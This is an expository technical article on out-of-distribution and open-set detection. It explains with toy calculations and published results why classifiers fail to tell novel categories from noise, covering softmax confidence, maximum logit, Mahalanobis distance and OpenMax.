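# Why neural networks confuse new categories with noise, and whether semantic structure can separate them

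## What counts as a new category and what counts as noise

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of categories that it learned from labelled examples. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of them. Some belong to a real category that was missing from the training data. Others are meaningless, such as static from a failed camera, debris or a page of ink blots. Researchers have built many detectors for unfamiliar inputs, under names such as out-of-distribution detection, open-set recognition and anomaly detection. Good detectors often recognize that an input is unfamiliar, but the usual tests do not measure whether they can distinguish a new category from noise.

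The difference between a new category and noise matters in practice. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) describes BugID, a project that gauged the health of streams by photographing and classifying the insects in them. The classifier covered 54 classes at about 90 percent accuracy, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net in a stream also brings up small rocks, leaves and trash. By a simple estimate from 2011, a detector tuned so that its two error rates matched would have missed 20 percent of the novel items and wrongly rejected 20 percent of the known ones. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until this problem was solved. Even then, rejecting novel items would be only half of what a biologist needs, because the biologist would want to keep species outside the 54 classes for study and discard the debris.

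### How a digit reader arrives at an answer

Take a simpler machine, a network that reads handwritten digits. It receives the pixels of an image as numbers and passes them through several layers of arithmetic. The last layer before the output holds the feature vector, *z*, a list of quantities each of which responds to something in the image, perhaps a closed loop or a long vertical stroke. For every digit *k* the network has learned a list of weights, *w*ₖ, and it multiplies features by weights and adds up the products to get a raw score for that digit, the logit ℓₖ = *w*ₖ · *z*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

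p(k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The sum in the denominator includes only the ten known digits, with no term for "none of these". So the ten probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, even if it shows a shoe. A probability of 0.95 for "4" means that if the image is one of the ten digits, it is very likely a 4.

Suppose the network has only the classes 4, 9 and 7, and an image produces logits of 8, 5 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.001. An image with logits of −2, −5 and −9, ten points lower for every class, gets exactly the same probabilities, because softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level.

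The features are also limited by training, which rewards whatever helps separate the labelled digits from one another. Training on digits therefore doesn't push a network to develop a feature for the pointed top of an A. Dietterich points out that a representation good enough to separate the digits may not be useful for spotting anomalies.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a three-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then tested it on other images. Its confidence, meaning the probability it gave its top answer, averaged 92 percent on typeface characters and 91 percent on random static. Both averages were higher than the 86 percent for the handwritten digits it misread.

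### Four inputs and the answers they deserve

Imagine giving this digit reader a clean 4, a smudged 4, the letter A and a square of random static.

A good system should label the clean 4 as a 4 with high confidence. The smudged 4 is still a 4 and should get the same label, with less confidence if the smudge is bad. If the ink has closed the top of the figure so that it might be a 9, the system should divide nearly all its probability between 4 and 9.

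The letter A is not a digit, so the system should decline to label it as one. It should keep the image, because similar images may turn up and the owner may want to add a class for them. The system should also decline to label the static as a digit, but that image contains nothing worth keeping.

Whether an input contains "nothing to keep" depends somewhat on what the user needs. If a scanner produces static every night at two o'clock, its repairman has found a pattern. The leaves in Dietterich's stream samples have a structure of their own, and a botanist might want them. For a digit reader, though, the A is a candidate for learning, unlike the static.

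### Three different things called noise

The word "noise" causes a lot of trouble here, because it covers three situations that call for different treatment.

Structureless input is static, in which every pixel is drawn at random, independently of its neighbours. It depicts nothing, so no label is right for it, and more examples would not help to find one. The system has to reject such an input and avoid building a category around it.

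The smudged 4 is a corrupted version of a familiar input, and it still has a known label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) class such corruptions as covariate shifts, which change the input but not its label. They distinguish these from semantic shifts, in which the input belongs to a class the model has never seen. They argue that for many uses, the right response to a noisy image, or to one from another hospital's scanner, is to classify it correctly. In those uses, a detector that flags every smudged digit is making a mistake, even though the smudges are unusual.

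Another kind of noise is random error in labels or measurements, as when an annotator looks at a clean 4 and types 9. Nothing in the image reveals the error, so it can be found only by comparison with other examples. If wrong labels are few and random, the correctly labelled 4s outweigh them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that practitioners often regard outliers as noise or measurement error and remove them before training. This is sensible, but if three genuine letters were mixed in with the digits, they would be removed too.

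Dietterich's list of threats to a competent classifier cuts across these three. An input may lie near the boundary between two classes, so that its features are ambiguous, like the smudged 4 that could be a 9. It may fall in a region with many labelling errors, say among hasty 1s and 7s that annotators mixed up. It may fall where training data is sparse, as a 7 with a crossbar does if few writers in the sample made one. Or it may belong to a class that was absent from training, which he calls the novel category problem. (Ambiguity produces aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove, and sparse data produces epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.)

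The letter A is clearly a novel category. The list has no separate entry for static. The closest is sparse data, since no training image looks like static, but training data is also sparse around the letter A.

### What the detection tasks ask for

Anomaly detection looks for departures from some notion of the normal. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* defines these departures using probability density. If p(x) is the density of normal data at a point x, the anomalies are all the points where p(x) is at or below a threshold τ. Dietterich instead defines an anomaly as a data point from a different process than the one that generates the normal data. The two definitions usually agree, but a 4 in very eccentric handwriting can be an anomaly under the first and not the second, because it has a low density but comes from the normal process. Under either definition, the detector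 only has to classify the image as "normal" or "anomalous", not identify the digit.

Open-set recognition also requires the system to reject inputs from classes missing in training, while still classifying inputs from known classes correctly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines out-of-distribution detection as finding test inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. It adds that most of the field uses "different distribution" to mean a different distribution of labels, which makes the task nearly identical to open-set recognition.

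Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ more in their traditional tests than in their definitions. For open-set recognition, researchers train a network on some classes of a dataset and test it on all of them. Dietterich's example trains on the digits 1 to 5 and tests on all ten. For out-of-distribution detection, they add a second dataset, so a network trained on digits might be tested on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Dietterich considers the second test mostly remote from real use, and also easier, because the two datasets differ in their overall image statistics.

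Applied to the four inputs, the definitions ask for these outputs:

| Input | Anomaly detection | Open-set recognition | Out-of-distribution detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 4 | normal | 4 | 4 |
| Smudged 4 | depends on what "normal" covers | 4 | usually 4; rejected in some high-risk uses |
| Letter A | anomalous | unknown | rejected |
| Static | anomalous | unknown | rejected |

The bottom two rows match in every column, so a system could meet all three definitions and still be unable to tell a letter from static.

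### How a good score can hide the difference

Researchers mostly evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Suppose the strangeness score is one minus the top softmax probability. Three digits score 0.02 (the clean 4), 0.05 (a clean 7) and 0.40 (the smudged 4). Four unfamiliar images score 0.30 (an A), 0.60 (a K), and 0.10 and 0.70 (two squares of static). Matching each unfamiliar image with each digit gives twelve pairs. The K and the second square of static score higher than all three digits, while the A and the first square score higher than only the two clean digits. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives a respectable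 AUROC of 0.83.

When the same scores are used to separate static from letters, static ranks above the letter in two of the four possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The usual benchmarks merge the question of whether an input is unfamiliar with the question of whether an unfamiliar input contains a pattern worth learning. The invented detector does quite well on the first question, but its score gives no information about the second. A benchmark that pools letters and static as "unfamiliar" would report only the 0.83.

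Published figures have the same gap. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 0.85 for typeface characters against digits and 0.90 for Gaussian static against digits, but neither figure measures how well the characters can be separated from the static. Such figures also vary a good deal between set-ups. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports 0.97 for the characters and 1.00 for Gaussian noise with a softmax score. With mutual information, a score intended to capture epistemic uncertainty, it reports 0.96 for the characters but 0.17 for the noise, which means that a real digit received a higher uncertainty score than noise more than four times in five.

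Familiar but ambiguous inputs also complicate the first question, as the smudged 4 did in the toy example. Li and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, choosing ones that each contain objects from several classes. Although these photographs come from the same distribution the networks trained on, scores based on the logits separated them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

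AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of ordinary digits, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be correct, and a person checking them for new categories would mostly see ordinary digits.

### An earlier attempt to draw the line

In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input. They use "novelty" for classes that are absent from training but related to it, such as a new breed for a network that knows dog breeds, and "anomaly" for unrelated material, including background patches and Gaussian noise. They trained a small network on the digits 2, 6 and 7, then tested it on the digits 5, 9 and 1 and on noise. With ordinary classifier training, the AUROC was 0.92 for the new digits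 and 0.99 for noise. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the known digits, the network also accepted a third of the new digits as known, but fewer than 1 percent of the noise images.

On this evidence, new categories are harder to notice than static, and Masana and colleagues urged the field to work on them. But they separate new categories from anomalies by similarity to the training data rather than by structure. Their anomalies for the digit network include static, photographs of animals and vehicles, and photographs of house numbers, which are also digits, including 2s, 6s and 7s.

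Static can also be harder to detect than unfamiliar photographs. When the same researchers trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an existing softmax-based detector called ODIN scored about 0.40 on two other photograph collections and 0.10 on Gaussian noise. All three scores are worse than guessing, so the detector also failed on the photographs, though less badly than on the noise.

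Later taxonomies did not keep the split. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) found that reviews agree poorly on how outliers, anomalies and novelties differ. Yang and colleagues treat novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection as the same problem and evaluate them the same way. The remaining difference is in attitude. People who work on novelty detection tend to see a strange input as material for later learning, while people who work on anomaly detection tend to suspect an error or a fraud. So the idea that some unfamiliar inputs are worth learning still motivates research, but no score measures whether an input is worth learning.

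*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) updates that taxonomy. It merges open-set recognition into out-of-distribution detection and describes semantic anomaly and novelty detection as inactive, partly because results on the common one-class tests had reached around 99 percent. For models that match images to text, it counts as out-of-distribution any image that fits none of the class names the user supplies, which includes both the A and the static. Masana's distinction remains mainly as a matter of degree, in the terms "near" and "far" out-of-distribution, which Li and colleagues still use.

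*Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, a doctoral thesis by Sun (2023), describes detecting inputs that fall outside the known classes and then learning the new classes among them. The learning step assumes there are classes to find, and it receives any static the detector flags along with the letters. A single A is also weak evidence of a new category, because a category is a repeatable kind of thing and one image cannot show that it repeats. A person would recognize the A at a glance, but that person already knows the alphabet. It is much less clear whether a digit reader could recognize it without either more As to compare or some stored knowledge of how categories relate, such as a semantic network (a graph of concepts joined by relations like "is a").

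## How a classifier scores inputs it has never seen

The simplest detectors of unfamiliar inputs reuse the probabilities, logits and feature vector that a classifier already computes. They score one image at a time and need no stored knowledge of how categories relate. If a single unfamiliar input were enough to determine whether it is novel or meaningless, these scores would be the way to do it with the least extra computation.

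### A small calculation

Suppose that the digit reader again knows only the classes 4, 9 and 7, and that it has just three features, which respond to crossing strokes, a closed loop and a bar along the top. Crossing strokes count towards a 4, a loop towards a 9 and a top bar towards a 7. Each feature has a weight of 2 for its own digit and −1 for the other two. With invented feature values, the four familiar inputs come out like this:

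| Input | Strokes, loop, bar | Logits for 4, 9, 7 | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8, −4, −4 | over 0.999 |
| Smudged 4 | 1.75, 0, 0 | 3.5, −1.75, −1.75 | 0.99 |
| Letter A | 2, 0.5, 0 | 3.5, −1, −2.5 | 0.99 |
| Static | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 0.79 |

The crossbar of the A excites the crossing-strokes feature half as strongly as a clean 4 does, and the small triangle at its top looks a little like a loop. The logit for 4 is therefore 2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.5, which is 4.5 more than the logit for 9. Softmax turns that lead into odds of about ninety to one, so the network assigns 99 percent confidence to 4. The confidence is high even though the A is a poor match for a 4, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and the A is a worse match for a 9 or a 7.

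Li and colleagues produced the same effect in a real network, which they trained to tell cars from trucks and then tested on dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly identical to its confidence on actual trucks. The features that separate trucks from cars happened to match something in the pictures of dogs.

### Scaling an input up

A classifier's confidence can even grow as an input moves away from all the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

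The proof starts from the fact that every such unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single weighted sum plus a constant. The logit for class *k* is then

ℓₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Other patterns of on and off units give other values of vₖ and aₖ. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

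Multiplying every pixel of an image x by a growing number α moves the input along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, and the top class's lead over every other class grows linearly with α. Its softmax probability therefore approaches one.

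With two classes, if the top class's score leads the other's by 0.5, its probability is 0.62. Ignoring the constants, making the input ten times as large raises the lead to 5 and the probability to 0.993, and making it twenty times as large raises them to 10 and 0.99995, even though the larger input contains no more evidence for the class.

The theorem needs two mild conditions: no two classes may have exactly the same vₖ in a region, and the direction must not be one of the rare ones in which two classes tie for first place. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard way to soften overconfident probabilities, does not help because α can always grow large enough to offset the constant.

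Softmax alone does not cause this. Hein and colleagues also considered radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored training example. Far from the data, the units' outputs and the logits approach zero, so the probability of each class approaches one over the number of classes. In a ReLU network, the logits instead continue along straight lines however far the input moves from the data.

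Images have a limited range of brightness, so they cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to them. To test what happens in practice, they took images of random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor α that raised the network's confidence to 99.9 percent. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, about 99 percent or more of the images still received over 95 percent confidence on all four datasets they tried.

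### Whether noise gets less confidence than a new category

Ordinary, unscaled inputs may fall into a useful order, with high confidence for known classes, middling confidence for new categories and low confidence for noise. The digit network of Hein and colleagues seems to fit this pattern. Its average confidence was 99 percent on digits, 82 percent on handwritten letters and 46 percent on noise, which the researchers made by smoothing static or shuffled pixels to create some larger blotches. Letters were also harder to detect than noise, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.998.

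The order does not hold for other networks. Their CIFAR-10 network gave 76 percent confidence to photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, and 83 percent to noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was also highly confident about static. A middling confidence could therefore indicate either a new category or noise, depending on the network and how the noise was generated.

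Hein and colleagues also adjusted their noise images to raise a network's confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The digit network's average confidence on the adjusted images rounded to 100 percent, although they still looked nothing like digits.

### The maximum logit and missing features

One repair is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit as the score. In the toy example it is 8 for the clean 4 and only 3.5 for the A, so the overall level that softmax throws away does contain a warning. A detector based on the maximum logit treats an image as novel when this number is low. (Very large inputs still defeat it, because the top logit normally climbs along with α.)

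Why the maximum logit should be low for a new category is less obvious. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that it falls because familiar features are missing, and that the network detects nothing new at all. Their argument starts from the logit formula, written out feature by feature:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

where zⱼ is the activation of feature *j* and wⱼₖ its weight for class *k*. In the network they examined, the weights of each feature added up to almost zero across the classes, as they do exactly in the toy example. A positive weight therefore raises a class relative to the others, and a negative weight lowers it. Since a feature can be present or absent in an image, there are four types:

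| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | positive presence: the logit gets a boost | positive absence: the logit misses a boost |
| Negative weight | negative presence: the logit takes a penalty | negative absence: the logit escapes a penalty |

The A's top logit is 4.5 points below that of the clean 4. Its weaker crossing strokes account for 4 of those points (positive absence), and the hint of a loop accounts for the other 0.5 (negative presence). According to the Familiarity Hypothesis, real detectors also rely mostly on missing familiar features. None of the four types covers the A's pointed top, because the network has no feature for it.

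Dietterich and Guyer counted the features with an activation of at least 1. Images of known classes had about 10 such features on average, and images of novel classes had about 6. Novel images activated fewer features at every threshold they tried, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

This is good evidence that novel images lack familiar features. But a picture of nothing would presumably lack them too, and the comparison included no such pictures. In the toy example, the static has a lower top logit than the A, and a badly smudged digit's top logit could fall anywhere between the two.

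### Maximum logit against Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them. The first was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, a popular score that measures how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images.

To compute the distance, one averages the feature vectors of each class *c* to get a centre μ_c, and records in a covariance matrix Σ how much the features vary around their centres and how they vary together. The squared distance from a feature vector z to a class is

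d_c(z)² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the distance to the nearest class serves as the novelty score. If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each deviation by the feature's usual spread, squaring it and adding up the results. A deviation of 2 adds only 1 to the total if the feature has a standard deviation of 2, but it adds 16 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

The Mahalanobis distance uses every feature for every class, including features unrelated to that class. A logit weights the features that were useful for its own class during training, so it should do better if familiarity with a particular class matters most.

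For the test, the researchers trained networks on some classes of a dataset and had them separate those classes from the rest. On the three smaller datasets they repeated this with five random choices of known and novel classes. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Known and novel classes | Maximum logit | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
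| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

(They also tested DICE, which prunes most of the final weights before scoring.)

The maximum logit beat the Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin on all five datasets, and on several of them the distance performed close to chance. The maximum logit beat the plain softmax probability by much less, and on the smaller datasets the gap was no larger than the typical variation between random splits. The result fits the hypothesis, though a distance can also fail for more mundane reasons, such as poorly scaled features.

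### Blurred objects

If a low score means that familiar features are missing, hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, by blurring the main object as an extreme form of covering it up. The AUROC was 0.671 when both known and novel objects were sharp. It fell to 0.540 (95 percent confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571) when they blurred only the known objects.

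The detector was not strong to begin with, and the blurring removed about three quarters of its margin over chance. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the novel objects would also have rejected most of the blurred ones.

The logit formula explains why the detector mistakes corruption for novelty. A feature's activation is near zero both when blur has wiped the feature out and when the object never had it. In the toy example, the smudged 4 and the letter A both have a top logit of exactly 3.5. To tell them apart, the detector would need some sign that the missing features should have been there, such as information about how blur changes a picture.

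### A familiar object beside a novel one

A familiar object in the same image can also mask missing features. If a clean 4 is written next to an A, and each feature in the toy network records its strongest response anywhere in the image, the crossing-strokes feature has a value of 4 and the loop feature has a value of 0.5. The top logit is then 7.5, close to the 8 that a clean 4 produces on its own, so the A goes unnoticed.

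Dietterich and Guyer expect the same failure in photographs, although they infer this from the mechanism and do not report an experiment. A detector that responds to a lack of familiarity, rather than to novelty itself, would miss a novel object when a familiar one is also in the frame, because the familiar object is enough to make the whole image score as familiar. They suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately, which requires a generic object detector. They also expect that an attacker could hide a novel object by making small changes to the image that raise any one logit.

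### Training on additional classes

Third, they predicted that a network would recognize novelty better after learning more categories, even categories that were not in the test. They picked 10 known and 10 novel classes at random from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the 10 known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the score was the largest logit among the 10 known classes. The additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

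Many features also became more specialized with 90 classes. In the network with 10 classes, most features were active on 30 to 50 percent of the known images, and none on fewer than 20 percent. With 90 classes, five were active on at most 2 percent. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones. The Mahalanobis distance improved much less with the new features, reaching only 0.588.

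This is the largest improvement in any of their tests, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis in particular, because the second network was trained on far more images and nearly any account of novelty detection predicts that better features help. For telling new categories from noise, it is more interesting that the network improved by learning what objects in other categories look like, rather than by getting better at judging an isolated image with the knowledge it already had.

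Dietterich and Guyer compare the limits of such networks to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. Kittens raised with vertical lines would later chase a rod held upright but ignore one held horizontally. The analogy is loose, but it illustrates their worry that a network may be unable to detect variation that was missing from its training.

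### When the novel category lacks nothing

The hypothesis also implies that a new category should go undetected if it shares the features of a known one. Li and colleagues found such a case when they trained a network to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network classified the known categories with 95 percent accuracy, but the feature vectors of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Nothing in training had required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it used to recognise cats were also present in dogs.

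To find out how much of this problem lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from image features labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. No real detector has this advantage. Yet the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. Even with features from the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale image data, its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They call this error irreducible. That is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but a detector that has never seen the unfamiliar images is unlikely to do better.

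Some of the error also comes from features that don't help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Keeping only the combinations of features that best detected a particular unfamiliar collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. This supports the criticism that the distance uses too many features. However, the best selection for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals, so choosing the right features requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar inputs will appear.

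Using logits did not solve the problem either. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar collections, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet images passed as familiar. At that threshold, the softmax score also misclassified 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images as familiar on average, and the maximum logit misclassified more than 60 percent. On pictures of striped textures, all the logit-based scores performed about as well as guessing, because the networks confidently assigned many of them to known classes.

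Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure the wrong things. The user wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data, but a logit-based score measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, and a distance measures how unusual the features are. Dietterich and Guyer instead interpret the maximum logit as a measure of familiar content, and they think this view is more likely to lead to improvements than treating it as a measure of uncertainty. Both groups agree that the main limitation lies in the features the network has learned.

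They also agree that training on additional classes helps. Li and colleagues found that models improved sharply if they had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, though their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images changed little. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from that larger version, so those models had already seen the supposedly novel categories. This is the most extreme case of the effect of the 80 additional classes, and it raises the question of how novel the test images were.

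### The return of the Mahalanobis distance

The prediction about the Mahalanobis distance has held up worst. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared a dozen detectors, including RMDS++, a modern Mahalanobis method that first rescales every feature vector to length one and also corrects for how unusual the image is relative to the training data as a whole. On ImageNet, averaged over three network designs, RMDS++ reached an AUROC of 0.868, against 0.817 for the top softmax probability. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, a fairly hard pairing, RMDS++ scored 0.888 against 0.872.

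The comparison omits the maximum logit and uses separate datasets, whereas Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from a single dataset. Still, a Mahalanobis method that does slightly better than softmax on a hard pairing is well above the near-random results in their table. At least part of the earlier failure probably came from the particular version of the distance used, so that failure should not count as strong support for the hypothesis.

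Rescaling the activations to length one removes their overall strength and keeps only their proportions. In the toy example, the smudged 4 becomes identical to the clean 4, because the smudge weakened its only active feature without adding another. The A remains slightly different because it keeps its hint of a loop. A detector that ignores overall strength could therefore accept some corrupted inputs and still flag the A. However, real smudges rarely weaken all features evenly, and the static in the example remains even more different than the A.

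Pasarkar and Dieng's method, the Vendi Novelty Score, also uses rescaled feature vectors. It measures how much more diverse a class's training images would become if the new image joined them. In practice, the method reduces each class to its main direction in feature space, *u*, and computes (u · h)², where *h* is the new image's rescaled feature vector. The less *h* aligns with *u*, the more novel the image. The method then combines the results for the most probable classes, with weights based on the softmax probabilities. Its average AUROC was 0.885 on ImageNet and 0.931 on CIFAR-10, the highest in the main comparison on each.

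Despite its name, this score measures a lack of familiarity. Any image that lines up badly with the known classes counts as novel, whatever it contains. The core of the Familiarity Hypothesis therefore still holds, but an image can be unfamiliar in the proportions of its features as well as in their number or strength. Pasarkar and Dieng give another reason not to rely on strength alone. Some detectors assume that known images produce higher average activations than unfamiliar ones, but this is not necessarily true of transformers. The counts of 10 and 6 active features came from a convolutional network, which is an older design.

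The Vendi Novelty Score was tuned by testing how well it separated training images from Gaussian static, which the paper acknowledges may not represent what a deployed system meets. Static is convenient when no real unfamiliar images are available, but using it to stand in for novelty means that nothing in the tuning encourages the score to distinguish new categories from noise. New categories that resemble known ones also remain difficult. On the hardest ImageNet test, the score accepted 76 percent of the unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold.

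*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also favours the Mahalanobis distance, but applies it to features from two depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10. An early layer supplies 128 features that capture texture, and a late layer supplies 512 that capture what the image depicts. Including the early layer addresses a weakness of relying on late features alone, since it may retain information that later layers discard as useless for classification. The method is calibrated using a fixed set of house-number photographs as examples of unfamiliar images, so part of its performance may depend on having seen such images beforehand. Li and colleagues found that useful features do not transfer between collections of unfamiliar images, which is a reason for caution about how well the method would work on other collections.

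A detector that measured distance separately at the two depths could, in principle, distinguish novelty from noise. A photograph of a new animal should have ordinary textures and unusual content, static should be unusual in both, and a blurred familiar object might be unusual mainly in its texture. *Don't Collapse Your Features* joins both sets of features into one list before measuring, which produces a single number that doesn't separate the two distances.

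### Known and unknown names in language models

Image classifiers seem to have no feature that switches on for novelty, but at least some language models have one for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 language models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

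They then analyzed the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they took the difference between how often it was active on known names and how often it was active on unknown ones. To find features that work for names in general, they calculated this difference separately for each of the four kinds of name and picked the features whose smallest difference was largest. One of these features responds to known names, such as LeBron James, and another responds to names that the model can't recall facts about, such as the invented player Wilson Brown.

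When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the unknown-name feature in a version of Gemma 2 tuned for conversation, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening it could also make the model respond that it had no information about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature also reduces the attention from later parts of the model to the name, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts.

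So a network can represent unfamiliarity with an active feature, and the Familiarity Hypothesis does not describe every network. The difference plausibly comes from the training data. Text contains many names that appear too rarely for a model to learn anything about them, so a model trained on text processes many unfamiliar inputs during training, while a classifier trained on ten digits does not.

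However, this does not separate new things from noise. The features were selected by comparing names familiar to the model with unfamiliar ones, and all of these names came from a database of real things. Because the comparison included no meaningless strings of letters, it gives no reason to expect that the unknown-name feature would treat an obscure footballer differently from a random run of consonants. The feature is active on both "Wilson Brown" and "Michael Joordan", an obvious misspelling, which suggests that it may not. A language model may well be able to tell that "Wilson Brown" looks like a name and "xqzvt" does not, but it would have to use what it has learned about how names are built rather than the unknown-name feature.

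## Training a classifier to reject what it does not know

A detector that uses only a trained classifier's scores depends on the class boundaries learned in training. Researchers have also tried to change those boundaries so that each known class covers a limited region and the classifier can answer "unknown".

### Why the digit classes have no outer edge

Call the three features of the toy digit reader a (crossing strokes), b (closed loop) and c (top bar). With their weights of 2 and −1, the lead of 4 over 9 is

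ℓ₄ − ℓ₉ = (2a − b − c) − (2b − a − c) = 3(a − b)

and its lead over 7 is 3(a − c). The network therefore answers "4" whenever crossing strokes are the strongest feature, whether the features are (2, 0.5, 0), as for the letter A, or (2000, 500, 0). The three digits divide the whole feature space among themselves, and each digit's share goes on forever. Rejecting every answer with less than 95 percent confidence only removes a strip along the borders. Any input whose crossing strokes exceed both other features by 1.3 still passes as a 4, however large the numbers get.

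Ordinary training does not bound these regions. The loss increases when a training image falls on the wrong side of a border, but not when a class's region extends into the empty space beyond the training images. Bounding a class means drawing a closed surface around its examples and treating everything outside as unknown. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, use the term "open space risk" for the danger of labelling inputs far from the training data. They note that the original definition does not specify how to measure "far", or in which space.

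### OpenMax step by step

OpenMax bounds the region assigned to each class after training, without changing the network's weights. It measures distances between whole lists of logits, which tend to follow a typical pattern for each class. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales, but not the logit for baseballs.

For each class, OpenMax first averages the logits of all the training images that the network classified correctly. In the toy network, suppose the average for 4 is the logits of the clean 4, (8, −4, −4). OpenMax then measures how far each of those training images lies from the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the experiments). The fitted curve describes how far from the average genuine members of the class can lie. OpenMax uses it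 to convert a new image's distance from the class average into a probability that the image is an outlier.

The next step moves part of the class's logit to an added "unknown" class. If class *j* keeps the fraction ωⱼ of its logit, which shrinks as the outlier probability grows, the new logits are

ℓ′ⱼ = ωⱼℓⱼ  and  ℓ′_unknown = Σⱼ (1 − ωⱼ)ℓⱼ

Bendale and Boult apply this correction only to the top-ranked classes. They then compute the final probabilities with a softmax over the known classes and the unknown class. OpenMax rejects the image if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

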